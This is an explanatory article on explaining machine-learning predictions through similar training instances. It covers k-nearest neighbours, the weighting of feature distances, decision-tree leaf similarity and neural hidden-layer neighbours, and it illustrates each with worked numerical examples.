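# Explaining a Model's Prediction by How It Treats Similar Instances

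## What it means to explain a prediction by similar instances

A similarity-based explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by showing the user similar data items and their labels. Suppose a program that sorts photographs by the animal in them labels a new photograph "cat". The explanation consists of three similar older photographs of cats, with the caption "This picture is a cat because pictures like it were cats." It contains no formula or list of important pixels, and the user needs no statistics to follow it.

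The program in the example is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An instance is a single item of data, such as a photograph, a text or a loan application. Developers build the classifier from a collection of training instances, each of which has a label, the correct answer that someone has recorded for it. A test instance, such as the user's new photograph, is one that was not used in training. The classifier's output for an instance is its prediction, which can differ from the label, even for a training instance.

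Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning* made this style of explanation widely known. He describes it as predicting that B will cause Y because B is similar to A, and A caused Y. In one of his examples, a physician sees a patient with a mild fever and an odd cough. She remembers someone with similar symptoms years ago, suspects the same disease, and takes blood to test for it.

The physician reasoned from the earlier patient, so when she mentions him she is reporting how she reached her suspicion. Some models work in the same way. For example, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) finds the k training instances closest to a new one and returns the most common label among them. In the chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar imagines such a classifier for images and holds that the k similar images fully explain its prediction. A neural network instead passes the input through many layers of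 multiplication, without looking up any old photographs. Anyone who explains its output with three old photographs of cats is therefore making a claim about the network that needs evidence.

### Where the words come from

Molnar's own term is "example-based explanation", and he uses it for a wide family. The earlier edition of his book gave the family a chapter with four members:

- counterfactual explanations, which present a changed version of the instance that would get a different prediction;
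- adversarial examples, which are instances that someone has altered in order to fool the model;
- prototypes, which are instances that represent the data well, along with "criticisms", which the prototypes represent badly;
- influential instances, which are training instances whose deletion would change the model considerably.

The chapter uses the plain display of similar instances as its motivating idea but gives it no section of its own. By March 2025, Molnar had split up the chapter in *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*. Counterfactuals are now among the methods for explaining individual predictions, prototypes are among the methods for describing a model as a whole, and adversarial examples and influential instances are in the part on neural networks. The name for this family of methods no longer heads any part of the book, although other researchers still use it.

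Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) use a second set of terms in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They call the general type "instance-based" and reserve "similarity-based" for explanations that support a prediction with instances like the one at hand. Their general type is somewhat narrower than Molnar's family because it presents training instances, whereas Molnar's includes counterfactuals, which can be instances that nobody ever recorded. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, make the same distinction by calling examples "natural" if they come straight from the training data. Usage remains loose, and *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) cites Molnar for the term "instance-based" but applies it to methods that estimate how training instances affect a model.

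All of these methods share a practical limit. In the third edition's chapter on *Influential Instances*, Molnar warns that returning instances makes sense only if people have a good way of taking them in. A photograph is easy to take in, but a row of several hundred numbers from a customer database is not, even if it is very similar to another row.

### The formal definition

Hanawa and colleagues write an instance as a pair $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the label. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ contains $N$ such pairs. The model $f$ receives a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ and returns the prediction $\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = f(x_{\text{test}})$. A relevance metric $R$ takes two instances and returns a number, and a higher number means that the training instance is more relevant to the test instance. The explanation is then the training instance with the highest score:

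$$\bar{z} = \arg\max_{z_{\text{train}} \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}}), \qquad z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}}).$$

An explanation with three neighbours shows the three training instances with the highest scores. A simple metric is the negative squared distance between the inputs, $R = -\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$, under which the most relevant training instance is the one with the closest input values.

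The correct label for the test instance is unknown, so the definition pairs that instance with the model's prediction, while it pairs each training instance with its recorded label. The definition puts no restriction on $R$, so even a function that returned random numbers would satisfy it. Whether the result explains the prediction therefore depends entirely on the choice of metric, and Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen.

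### What one neighbour can mean

There is a small mismatch in the same work. In prose, Hanawa and colleagues describe an explanation that shows similar training instances and the model's predictions for them. Their formula contains the labels of those instances and no predictions for them. The difference is easy to miss, because a photograph with "cat" written under it looks the same either way. In fact the word under the photograph can carry three separate claims:

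- the label claim: the recorded answer for this neighbour was "cat";
- the prediction claim: the model also returns "cat" for this neighbour;
- the training claim: training on this neighbour helped to produce the prediction for the new photograph.

A toy example shows how they can differ. A bank uses k-NN with k = 3 to predict whether applicants will repay a loan from their credit scores alone. The training set has five past borrowers. When the model makes a prediction for one of them, that borrower counts as his own nearest neighbour.

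| Borrower | Score | Label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 585 | defaulted | default |
| B | 590 | defaulted | default |
| C | 600 | repaid | default |
| D | 630 | repaid | repay |
| E | 645 | defaulted | repay |

A new applicant has a score of 620. The three closest borrowers are D, C and E. Two of them repaid, so the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

Suppose the bank shows the applicant borrower C as the reason. The label claim is true because C repaid. The training claim is also true, because without C the nearest three would be D, E and B, two of whom defaulted, and the prediction would flip. But the prediction claim is false. The model returns "default" for C because A and B are so close to him that they outvote his own label. The applicant would wrongly conclude that the model predicts repayment for people like C. Borrower E is the reverse case. The model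 predicts that E will repay, as it does for the applicant, but E defaulted, and deleting him would not change the applicant's prediction. All three claims hold only for D.

The label claim can be made exact with "example attribution", described in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025). This method gives every training instance a weight so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction. In the bank's model, C, D and E each have a weight of one third and the other instances have zero. With repayment counted as 1 and default as 0, the weighted labels add up to two thirds, which is the share of the vote for repayment.

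The training claim is the demanding one, and with more data it tends to fail for any single neighbour. Molnar trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict the sex of penguins from body measurements, then retrained it without each of the 222 training instances in turn. Deleting the most influential penguin shifted the predicted probability by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The shift can be larger for a particular prediction, but a neighbour with the right label and the right prediction may still have made almost no difference. Influential instances can also oppose a prediction, and *AIDE* (Nematov, 2024) selects both opposing and supporting ones.

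The prediction claim is easy to check by running the model on the neighbour. Poché and colleagues complain that methods do not always do this check, and that a "similar" example with a different prediction will confuse the user it should reassure. The check also works on instances that were never in the training set. For example, the bank could run its model on last month's applicants, who have no labels yet because their loans are still open. If it tried every possible score, it would find that the model predicts repayment for everyone above 607.5 and default for everyone below. The training claim cannot apply to instances outside the training set, because they cannot have helped produce the prediction.

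### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman was skeptical of the word "similar". In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970, reprinted 1972), he argued that a statement of similarity is incomplete until the speaker says in what respect the two things are alike.

Goodman considers three ways to define similarity by shared properties and rejects each. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, because any two things have some property in common. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The third definition counts shared properties, so that a pair with more of them is more alike. But Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, and in a universe of $n$ things any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes. In a universe of a cat, a dog and a truck, for example,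 the cat and the dog share two classes, namely the pair of them and all three together, and the cat and the truck also share two. Because the count is the same for every pair, it can't show which pairs are more alike.

The remaining option is to weigh properties by importance, which depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership. Another example is three glasses, where the first two look most alike because they hold colourless liquid and the third holds red. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of dye, so a thirsty person would group the first and third together.

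Similarity still depends on somebody's choices when a dataset's fixed list of features replaces the arbitrary classes that the counting argument allows. Somebody chose the list, and the units can weight the features without anyone noticing. Suppose the new applicant is 30 years old and earns 40 thousand a year. One past borrower is 50 and earned 41 thousand, and another is 31 and earned 52 thousand. With income in thousands, the squared distances are 401 and 145, so the younger borrower is the nearest neighbour. With the same incomes in hundreds, the distances are 500 and 14,401, so the older borrower is nearest. *This part looks alike this* (2025) lists robustness to such differences of scale among the requirements for a distance on raw features, along with support for features of different types.

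Goodman's fifth stricture is about prediction and applies directly to Molnar's blueprint. If several plotted measurements fall on a straight line, a next point on the line would be like the earlier ones, but so would a point far off it, since some curve runs through all of them. "B is like A" therefore supports any prediction until someone specifies which likeness counts.

Goodman adds that once we specify the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. If the model classifies the new photograph as a cat because the photograph shows whiskers and pointed ears, as the old ones do, then those features explain the prediction and the old photographs only illustrate it. Explanation by similarity then seems to reduce to explanation by features. This objection may not hold for neural networks, where the respect in which two images are alike is often a long list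 of numbers with no short description in words. Showing the images could then be the most practical way to convey it.

The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept much of the objection but answer it for human judgement. They grant that if Mary says John is similar to Bill, the listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. But they argue that the act of comparing systematically determines which respects matter, so human similarity is flexible without being arbitrary. They cite an experiment by Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar in the context of pets than with no context.

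This answer creates a new difficulty for explanations of models. A person comparing two photographs works out for herself in what respect they are similar, while the relevance metric determines this by a different process. Poché and colleagues give the example of two items that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. She would then misunderstand the prediction even though she was shown the right neighbour.

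### Faithful or merely convincing

Hanawa and colleagues require similarity-based explanations to be faithful and plausible. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing readers find the explanation.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A metric that compares photographs pixel by pixel does not use the model, so it returns the same neighbours for a photograph whether the classifier is excellent or has random parameters. If those neighbours are cats, the user will probably be satisfied. The two requirements can also conflict. A faithful explanation of the bank's prediction includes borrower E, who was counted in the vote and defaulted, but the bank would sound more convincing if it left him out.

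Even a faithful choice of neighbours can mislead. The *Introduction* to Molnar's third edition mentions a classifier for wolves and dogs that relied on snow in the background. Suppose it calls a husky in the snow a wolf, and a metric faithful to the model returns photographs of wolves in the snow as neighbours. Many users would focus on the animals rather than the snow.

Researchers disagree about how to choose the respect in which two instances are similar, which Goodman demanded be specified. One view uses the input data, so two loan applications are similar if their entries are close. Anyone can inspect this similarity, but it doesn't depend on the model. Another view uses the model's internal computation, so two photographs are similar if the network computes nearly the same numbers for both in one of its hidden layers, even if they look different to a person. A third view, the closest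 to the training claim, treats two instances as similar if training on them would change the model's parameters in the same direction. Sceptics doubt that the choice matters much, because they think a model's behaviour around one instance explains little about the model. For example, the bank's applicant could study borrowers C, D and E at length without learning that the line is at 607.5.

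## Similarity in the input data: the case-based view

The simplest way to choose similar instances is to compare the model's input data, such as the entries on two loan applications. A regulator who can't look inside a bank's model could still find similar applicants this way, provided the bank hands over its records.

The applicant can also check the comparison. If the bank shows her a past borrower with nearly the same income and debts, she can see that the figures are close and object that, unlike her, the borrower had no job at the time. She can't dispute the comparison this way if the bank chose the borrower because a network computed nearly the same 500 numbers for both applications. Arguing from similar cases is also familiar, because doctors, lawyers and loan officers already justify their decisions by precedent.

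### Reasoning from past cases

Artificial intelligence researchers began building programs on this habit in the 1980s and called the approach "case-based reasoning". *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes it as solving a new problem by recalling a similar earlier one and reusing what was learned from it. Molnar's example of the physician comes from this article, which specifies that the doctor is reminded of the earlier patient by important symptoms rather than by something such as hair colour. In another example, a drilling engineer notices that his measurements match those of an earlier blowout and avoids the mistake he made then. In a third, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan because she remembers a company in similar trouble.

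Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological studies in which both beginners and experts solved problems by using past cases. They also describe legal programs such as HYPO, which used precedents to build arguments for both parties in a dispute. An explanation that shows only the neighbours that agree with the prediction is more one-sided, because it presents evidence for only one outcome.

The reasoning follows a cycle of four steps. For the financial consultant, it might go like this:

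1. Retrieve: she searches her files for the most similar company and finds one that got its loan and then went bankrupt.
2. Reuse: she takes that outcome as a first answer, which is to refuse.
3. Revise: she adjusts the answer for the differences. The new company owns its building, so she recommends a smaller loan with the building as security.
4. Retain: she files the new case, with its eventual outcome, for next time.

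Developers can explain a model's predictions by coupling the model to a case-based system, an arrangement Poché and colleagues call "twin systems". The explanation is usually whatever the retrieve step returns. Dodge (2022) argues against case-based explanation in *Position* and points out that it consists only of retrieving and reusing. Nobody revises the old outcome to fit the new case, though revising took the most judgement in the consultant's work. Aamodt and Plaza consider the ability to adapt an old solution characteristic of case-based methods, and they wouldn't call a row of values with a class attached a typical case. So the success of precedent in medicine or law isn't strong evidence for showing people rows of a database.

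### A prediction made from three neighbours

The case-based view works best when the model is k-NN. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) contains an invented table of five patients with three lung measurements and the result of a Covid-19 test. Suppose a k-NN model with k = 3 has these patients as its training set, and a new patient has a lung capacity of 4.6 litres, 3.0 parts per million of carbon monoxide in her breath, and a diffusion capacity (how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood) of 84%. The last two columns give her squared distance to each patient, first with diffusion capacity as a percentage and then as a fraction.

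| Patient | Lung capacity (L) | Carbon monoxide (ppm) | Diffusion capacity | Covid-19 | Distance, using 84 | Distance, using 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 82% | yes | 10.37 | 6.37 |
| 002 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 95% | no | 121.05 | 0.06 |
| 003 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 76% | yes | 75.89 | 11.90 |
| 004 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 98% | no | 196.41 | 0.43 |
| 005 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 85% | yes | 5.10 | 4.10 |

For patient 005, the first distance is $(4.6-3.5)^2 + (3.0-4.7)^2 + (84-85)^2 = 1.21 + 2.89 + 1 = 5.10$. The three nearest patients, 005, 001 and 003, all had Covid-19, so the model predicts that the new patient has it too.

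The explanation here describes the model's entire calculation, which was to find these three patients and count their labels. Anyone with the table can repeat it, and deleting patients 002 and 004 would not change the prediction. Guidotti and colleagues therefore consider instance-based models one of three families that are interpretable by design, along with models built from rules and from feature importance.

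As with the borrowers' incomes earlier, changing the units changes the neighbours, and here it also changes the prediction. Storing diffusion capacity as a fraction instead of a percentage makes patients 002, 004 and 005 the nearest three, and the prediction changes to negative. The 11-point gap between the new patient and patient 002 adds 121 to the squared distance when measured in percentages, but only about 0.01 when measured in fractions.

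A common remedy is to divide each feature by its range in the training set. This gives squared distances of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.51 for patients 002, 004 and 005, so the prediction is again negative. This scaling is also a choice, because it gives the full range of lung capacity the same weight as the full range of carbon monoxide, and there may be no medical reason for that. Each version of the model used the neighbours shown, so each explanation is faithful. But a doctor who saw only the three patients could not tell that their selection depended on the units.

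### How similar is similar enough?

Even with a sensible distance, a user may not accept the neighbour as a reason. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) illustrates this with 172 mathematics journals, each rated A*, A, B or C and scored on five criteria, such as citations and articles per year. The manager of a journal with a B asks why it didn't get an A, and is told that a similar journal also has a B. She can ask how similar the two journals have to be for this to count, because a distance of 0.2 means little by itself. She can also ask why the remaining difference doesn't matter. Her journal may be slightly better on most criteria, and perhaps that is enough for an A.

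Hüllermeier's solution compares pairs of instances. It finds three other journals, *a*, *b* and *c*, such that *a* differs from *b* in the way that *c* differs from the manager's journal *d*. If *a* and *c* have an A and *b* has a B, she can see what separates the two ratings. For instance, *a* might differ from *b* only in publishing 100 more articles a year, and *c* might also publish 100 more than *d*. The method can also show that a difference is too small to matter, by finding two journals that differ by the same amount but both have a B.

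For features scaled to run from 0 to 1, one of his formulas for the strength of the analogy on a single feature is

$$v(a,b,c,d) = 1 - |(a-b)-(c-d)|$$

if $a-b$ and $c-d$ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The overall strength is the average over the features. Suppose the scores for number of articles are 0.70, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.27. The differences are 0.30 and 0.28, so the strength is 0.98. If *a* and *b* have equal impact factors, and so do *c* and *d*, the strength on that feature is 1 and the average is 0.99. The formula is brittle, however. If the impact factor of *d* were 0.01 lower, the second difference would be positive while the first was zero, and the average would drop to 0.49.

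An analogy doesn't need any journal close to *d*, which helps when the data is sparse. There are also far more candidates, since each of the 172 journals has 171 possible neighbours but about 4.9 million ordered triples of the others. This is also a weakness, because somebody determined to defend a rating could probably find a triple that supports it. Hüllermeier leaves open how to choose the best analogy and describes his evidence as anecdotal.

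### The same neighbours for every model

The main objection to plain input distance is that the neighbours don't depend on the model, just as when photographs are compared pixel by pixel. Suppose the hospital replaces k-NN with a neural network, which predicts that the new patient is negative. With diffusion capacity in percent, the nearest patients are still 005, 001 and 003, all of whom had Covid-19.

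Hüllermeier defends the practice by treating the neighbours as a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the real model. He argues that most learning methods are more likely to put two similar instances in the same class than to separate them. How well the neighbours stand in for the model depends on the data. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) tests this on 1,000 test images from each of two collections. It finds the training image nearest to each test image, using the numbers in a network's first layer, which are still close to the pixels, and compares that neighbour's label with the network's prediction. The two agreed 96.2% of the time for handwritten digits, but only 32.8% of the time for small colour photographs in ten classes. When the last layer was used instead, agreement on the photographs was 88.1%, which is a good reason to look for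 neighbours inside the model.

A neighbour's label can differ from the prediction even when its features are identical to the input's. In an earlier study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Dodge and co-workers generated explanations that reported how many people in the training set had exactly the same features as the defendant, and what share of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these identical people had the outcome the model predicted. Reweighting the features wouldn't help, because these people don't differ from the defendant on any of them. A k-NN model can't have this problem, since it predicts the majority label of its neighbours. Dodge concludes that case-based explanations are a bad idea for any model that isn't k-NN or something similar.

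According to Dodge, the problem is that these explanations relate the instance to the training data but leave out the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes. In the earlier loan example, the boundary was at a credit score of 607.5. A neighbour 20 points lower is across the boundary from an applicant with 620 but on the same side as an applicant with 700. An applicant can't tell from the neighbours which case is hers.

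Two of Dodge's other criticisms also apply to k-NN. The first is that data about people always lacks relevant features, and adding or removing a feature can reorder the neighbours. A car insurer's records may contain mileage and speeding but nothing about alcohol, so two drivers with similar records may differ in what matters most. The second is that the explainer may not need the model, but needs the training data and permission to show it. A few details about a past customer can identify her even without her name.

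### Letting the model set the weights

One reply to the main objection is to let the model decide how much each feature counts. A weighted distance multiplies each difference by a weight before adding up the squares:

$$d_w(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 (x_j - x'_j)^2}.$$

Changing a unit does the same thing by accident. For example, storing diffusion capacity as a fraction gives it a weight of 0.01. In global weighting, each feature has one weight for all instances. Poché and colleagues describe schemes that compute these weights from the trained network, so the neighbours depend on the model. If the hospital's network used only diffusion capacity, the weights would be 0, 0 and 1, and the neighbours would be patients 005, 001 and 003. If it used the other two measurements equally, the weights would be 1, 1 and 0, and the neighbours would be 002, 004 and 005.

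Global weights fail when the importance of one feature depends on another. Smokers have more carbon monoxide in their breath, so a good model might ignore that measurement for smokers and rely on it for everyone else, and no single weight is right for both groups. Local weights can vary from instance to instance. Nugent and Cunningham, for example, weight the distance by how much each feature contributed to the prediction being explained. Their method works for any model, but it has to generate artificial data around each instance, which Poché and colleagues consider impractical for large numbers of instances or features. Weerts (2019) calls the distance intuitive but notes that its usefulness had not been tested empirically.

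Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, instead lists how much each feature contributed to the model's output for every instance, then finds the nearest neighbours among these lists. One way to compute a contribution is to multiply the feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that feature. In a linear model the gradient for feature $j$ is a constant $w_j$, so the feature's contributions in two instances differ by $w_j x_j - w_j x'_j = w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, and COLE gives exactly the global weighted distance above. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so the weighting becomes local.

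All of these methods depend on the quality of the weights. Poché and colleagues warn that researchers have questioned whether such contribution scores capture what happens inside a network, and the same doubt applies to any neighbours chosen with them.

Weighting also makes input distance harder to check, which removes some of its appeal. The applicant could check that two incomes were close, but she can't easily check a distance in which income counts for a lot in her case and very little in someone else's. Hüllermeier expects users to reject a neighbour if they can't understand why it counts as similar, and Microsoft's design guidance lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall. One option is to show the weights along with the neighbours, as *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) does by presenting each feature's importance alongside similar examples.

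### Using a model that predicts by neighbours

The other reply is to use k-NN for the prediction itself, so that the neighbours are faithful by construction, though this may mean giving up a more accurate model. Dodge cites a 2021 survey by the data-science platform Kaggle in which k-NN was too uncommon to have its own category and could account for at most 3.3% of responses. By contrast, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) calls k-NN one of the most widely used techniques of its kind, and adds that nearest-neighbour search has become central to systems that retrieve passages of text for a query.

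Barceló and colleagues doubt that the neighbours are enough to explain a prediction, even for k-NN. They share Molnar's concern about instances with hundreds of features, and the neighbours don't show which features mattered. In their example, a model with k = 1 classifies black-and-white images of digits as 4 or 9. It classifies a test image as a 4 because the nearest neighbour is a 4, and showing that neighbour explains little else. They also find that changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels would change the prediction to a 9, and those pixels mark the difference in shape between the digits.

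This is a counterfactual explanation with as few changes as possible. Their other type of explanation is a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the rest take. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job and also have either savings or a guarantor, and refuses someone who has none of the three. Having no job is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Having neither savings nor a guarantor is another, and it is *minimal* because neither lack is sufficient alone. But only the first is *minimum*, meaning no sufficient reason has fewer features.

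Barceló and colleagues prove how hard it is to compute these explanations under three distances when k is odd. In the table, "fast" means that, for a fixed k, an algorithm exists whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the data. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason |
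|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (squared differences) | fast | fast | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |
| Number of differing yes/no features | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |

If checking whether a set of features is sufficient is fast, finding a minimal sufficient reason is fast too. One can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, keeping a feature only if the set is no longer sufficient without it.

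Euclidean distance is easier because of a cancellation. An instance $x$ is at least as close to $a$ as to $c$ when $\lVert x-a\rVert^2 \le \lVert x-c\rVert^2$. Both sides contain $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which cancels and leaves the linear condition

$$(a-c)\cdot x \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(a-c)\cdot(a+c).$$

The instances that get a given prediction therefore form a collection of regions with flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can search each region efficiently. But the number of regions grows quickly with k. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues show that under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. With absolute differences, the boundary between two instances is no longer flat, so this efficient search is not available.

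These results concern the worst case, and ordinary data can be easier. Barceló and colleagues used a laptop to compute explanations, including for some of the hard problems, on data with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training instances. However, they tested only k = 1, and the full collection of handwritten digits is much larger, with 60,000 training images.

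## Similarity inside the model: shared leaves, representations and prototypes

A distance that takes its weights from the model still starts from the input data. Another approach counts two instances as similar when the model processes them in similar ways. For example, two loan applications are neighbours if they pass the same tests in a decision tree.

The best argument for this view comes from how networks work. In a simple network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If two photographs produce exactly the same numbers in one layer, every later layer treats them identically, and they get the same prediction however different they look. Nearly equal numbers also limit how far the predictions can diverge. In the last hidden layer, the network usually computes its score for a class as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the representation (the list of numbers in that layer)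 and $w$ and $b$ are fixed after training. For two instances with representations $h$ and $h'$, the scores then differ by at most

$$|w \cdot h - w \cdot h'| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

The bound for two nearby inputs is usually much looser, because many layers can magnify a small difference.

This view also meets Goodman's demand to specify the respect in which two things are alike. They are alike in what the model computes at that point, so nobody has to decide how many litres of lung capacity should count as much as one part per million of carbon monoxide. However, the guarantee covers only the model's predictions. The neighbour's label can still contradict the prediction, as the records of identical defendants sometimes did in Dodge's study.

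### Shared leaves in decision trees

A decision tree sorts each instance into a leaf through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car is under five years old. To predict a car's price, the tree returns the average price of the training instances in the same leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

Chizzali (2022), in *LeafSim*, measures similarity as the share of trees in which two instances reach the same leaf. With $K$ trees, the score is

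$$s(x, x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{leaf}_k(x) = \text{leaf}_k(x')],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the leaves match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car dealer has a forest of three trees with one question each. The question in tree 1 is whether the engine is larger than 2 litres, in tree 2 whether the car is under 5 years old, and in tree 3 whether it has been driven less than 30,000 miles. The dealer wants a price for a 3-year-old car with a 3-litre engine and 20,000 miles, so the answer is yes in all three trees. The training set has five cars.

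| Car | Engine | Age | Miles | Price | Same leaf in | LeafSim score | Weight in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 L | 3 | 40,000 | £30,000 | trees 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 28% |
| B | 2.5 L | 4 | 45,000 | £27,000 | trees 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 28% |
| C | 3.0 L | 8 | 80,000 | £15,000 | tree 1 | 1/3 | 11% |
| D | 1.5 L | 7 | 15,000 | £9,000 | tree 3 | 1/3 | 33% |
| E | 1.2 L | 9 | 70,000 | £5,000 | none | 0 | 0% |

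The trees predict £24,000, £28,500 and £9,000, so the forest predicts £20,500. But the two cars with the highest LeafSim scores, A and B, sold for £28,500 on average, so a dealer who saw only those two would wonder why the prediction was so low. It is low because car D has a leaf to itself in tree 3 and therefore determines that tree's prediction of £9,000.

The last column corrects for this by dividing each match by the number of training instances in the leaf. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, define the weight of training instance $x_i$ as

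$$w(x_i, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{leaf}_k(x_i) = \text{leaf}_k(x)]}{n_k(x)},$$

where $n_k(x)$ is the number of training instances in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$. Car A shares one leaf with three training cars and another with two, so its weight is $(1/3 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 5/18$, or 28%. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted prices add up to exactly £20,500. The table is therefore as complete an explanation of this forest as the three patients were of the k-NN model. If all the leaves were the same size, both columns would rank the cars in the same order.

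Chizzali tested LeafSim on a dataset of roughly 100,000 used cars. His model builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its prediction is not an average of leaf prices, so the exact weights don't apply to it. He counts every tree equally and acknowledges that this may not be the most faithful choice.

His evidence comes mainly from two cars. The first is a BMW that the model priced accurately at about £31,000. The ten most similar training cars closely matched its price and most important features, and the 50 most similar scored about 80% on average. The second is an electric car, a type so rare in the data that the model's errors were about three times larger than for other fuels. No training car scored above 50%, and even the closest ones differed in brand, model and fuel. Such low scores would give a dealer good reason to distrust the price.

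Leaf similarity avoids the problem with units, because the same cars are under 5 years old whether the dealer records age in years or months. It also reflects sudden changes in the prediction. Plumb and colleagues created 200 instances with five features, only one of which affected the outcome, and the outcome jumped at certain values of that feature. The 20 training instances with the highest weights for each prediction almost always came from the same side of a jump as the instance itself, because the trees had learned to split there. A forest that had learned the bank's dividing line of 607.5 would likewise be unlikely to pair the applicant at 620 with borrower C at 600. In the experiment, though, the neighbours varied as much as the whole dataset on the four irrelevant features. This variation is faithful to the model, but an applicant may not accept a neighbour who differs from her in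 everything the model ignores.

Plumb and colleagues' method, MAPLE, then fits a linear formula to the weighted neighbours, so the user gets both instances and an estimate of how each feature affects the prediction. It can also explain a model that isn't a forest, by training a forest on that model's predictions instead of the labels. Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to random points around the instance, and measured how well each formula predicted the model's output at nearby points. MAPLE had the smaller error on seven of eight datasets, and on the eighth the difference was not statistically significant. When they widened the area around each instance, LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features.

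### Distance in a hidden layer

A neural network's representations can serve the same purpose as a tree's leaves. Caruana and colleagues proposed this in 1999 for networks with a single hidden layer. They ran every training instance through the network, recorded the numbers in the hidden layer, and explained a prediction with the training instances whose numbers were closest to those of the test instance.

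A modern network has many hidden layers. The model determines what counts as similar within each layer, but the developer chooses which layer to use, and the neighbours depend on that choice. Dong and colleagues show this using a photograph of a blue car on a white background and a network with 20 convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. In the earliest layers, the nearest training images share the photograph's blue-and-white colouring but often show something else. Around layers 7 to 14, they show a similar bonnet, headlights and visible wheels. In the last three layers, most are cars of some kind, but a few look quite unlike the one in the photograph.

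The EBE-DNN method uses the representations from one layer as the input to k-NN. With ten neighbours, each prediction is based on ten training images instead of a network trained on 50,000. For small colour photographs in ten classes, k-NN using layer 16 or 19 was about as accurate as the original network, but k-NN using layer 15 was much less accurate. For handwritten digits, k-NN using any layer except the first was slightly more accurate than the network. The number of neighbours affected accuracy much less than the choice of layer.

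Dong and colleagues conclude that the explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true of the k-NN model, whose predictions the ten neighbours fully explain. But k-NN and the network can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. If each is wrong on 10% of images, they could disagree on as many as 20%, and on those images the neighbours explain a prediction that the network didn't make.

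### Checking every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid choosing a layer by searching for neighbours in all of them. Their method takes a trained network and a calibration set, which consists of labelled instances that the developers did not use for training. It then works as follows:

1. Run the test instance through the network and record the output of each layer.
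2. In each layer, find the k training instances with the closest outputs and note their labels.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label.
4. Find the share of calibration instances that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours, and predict the label with the highest share.

In symbols, if $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels in layer $\lambda$, the count for label $j$ is

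$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} |\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}|.$$

If $A$ is the collection of counts for the calibration instances, each computed with its correct label, the share is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

Papernot and McDaniel call the highest share the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose a network has three layers and the method finds five neighbours in each. For a new photograph, the neighbours are three cats and two dogs in the first layer, four cats and a dog in the second, and five cats in the third. For the label "cat", 3 of the 15 neighbours have a different label. If 12 of 100 calibration photographs have three or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the share for "cat" is 0.12. For "dog", 12 neighbours have a different label, and if only one calibration photograph has 12 or more such neighbours, the share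 is 0.01. The method therefore predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.12.

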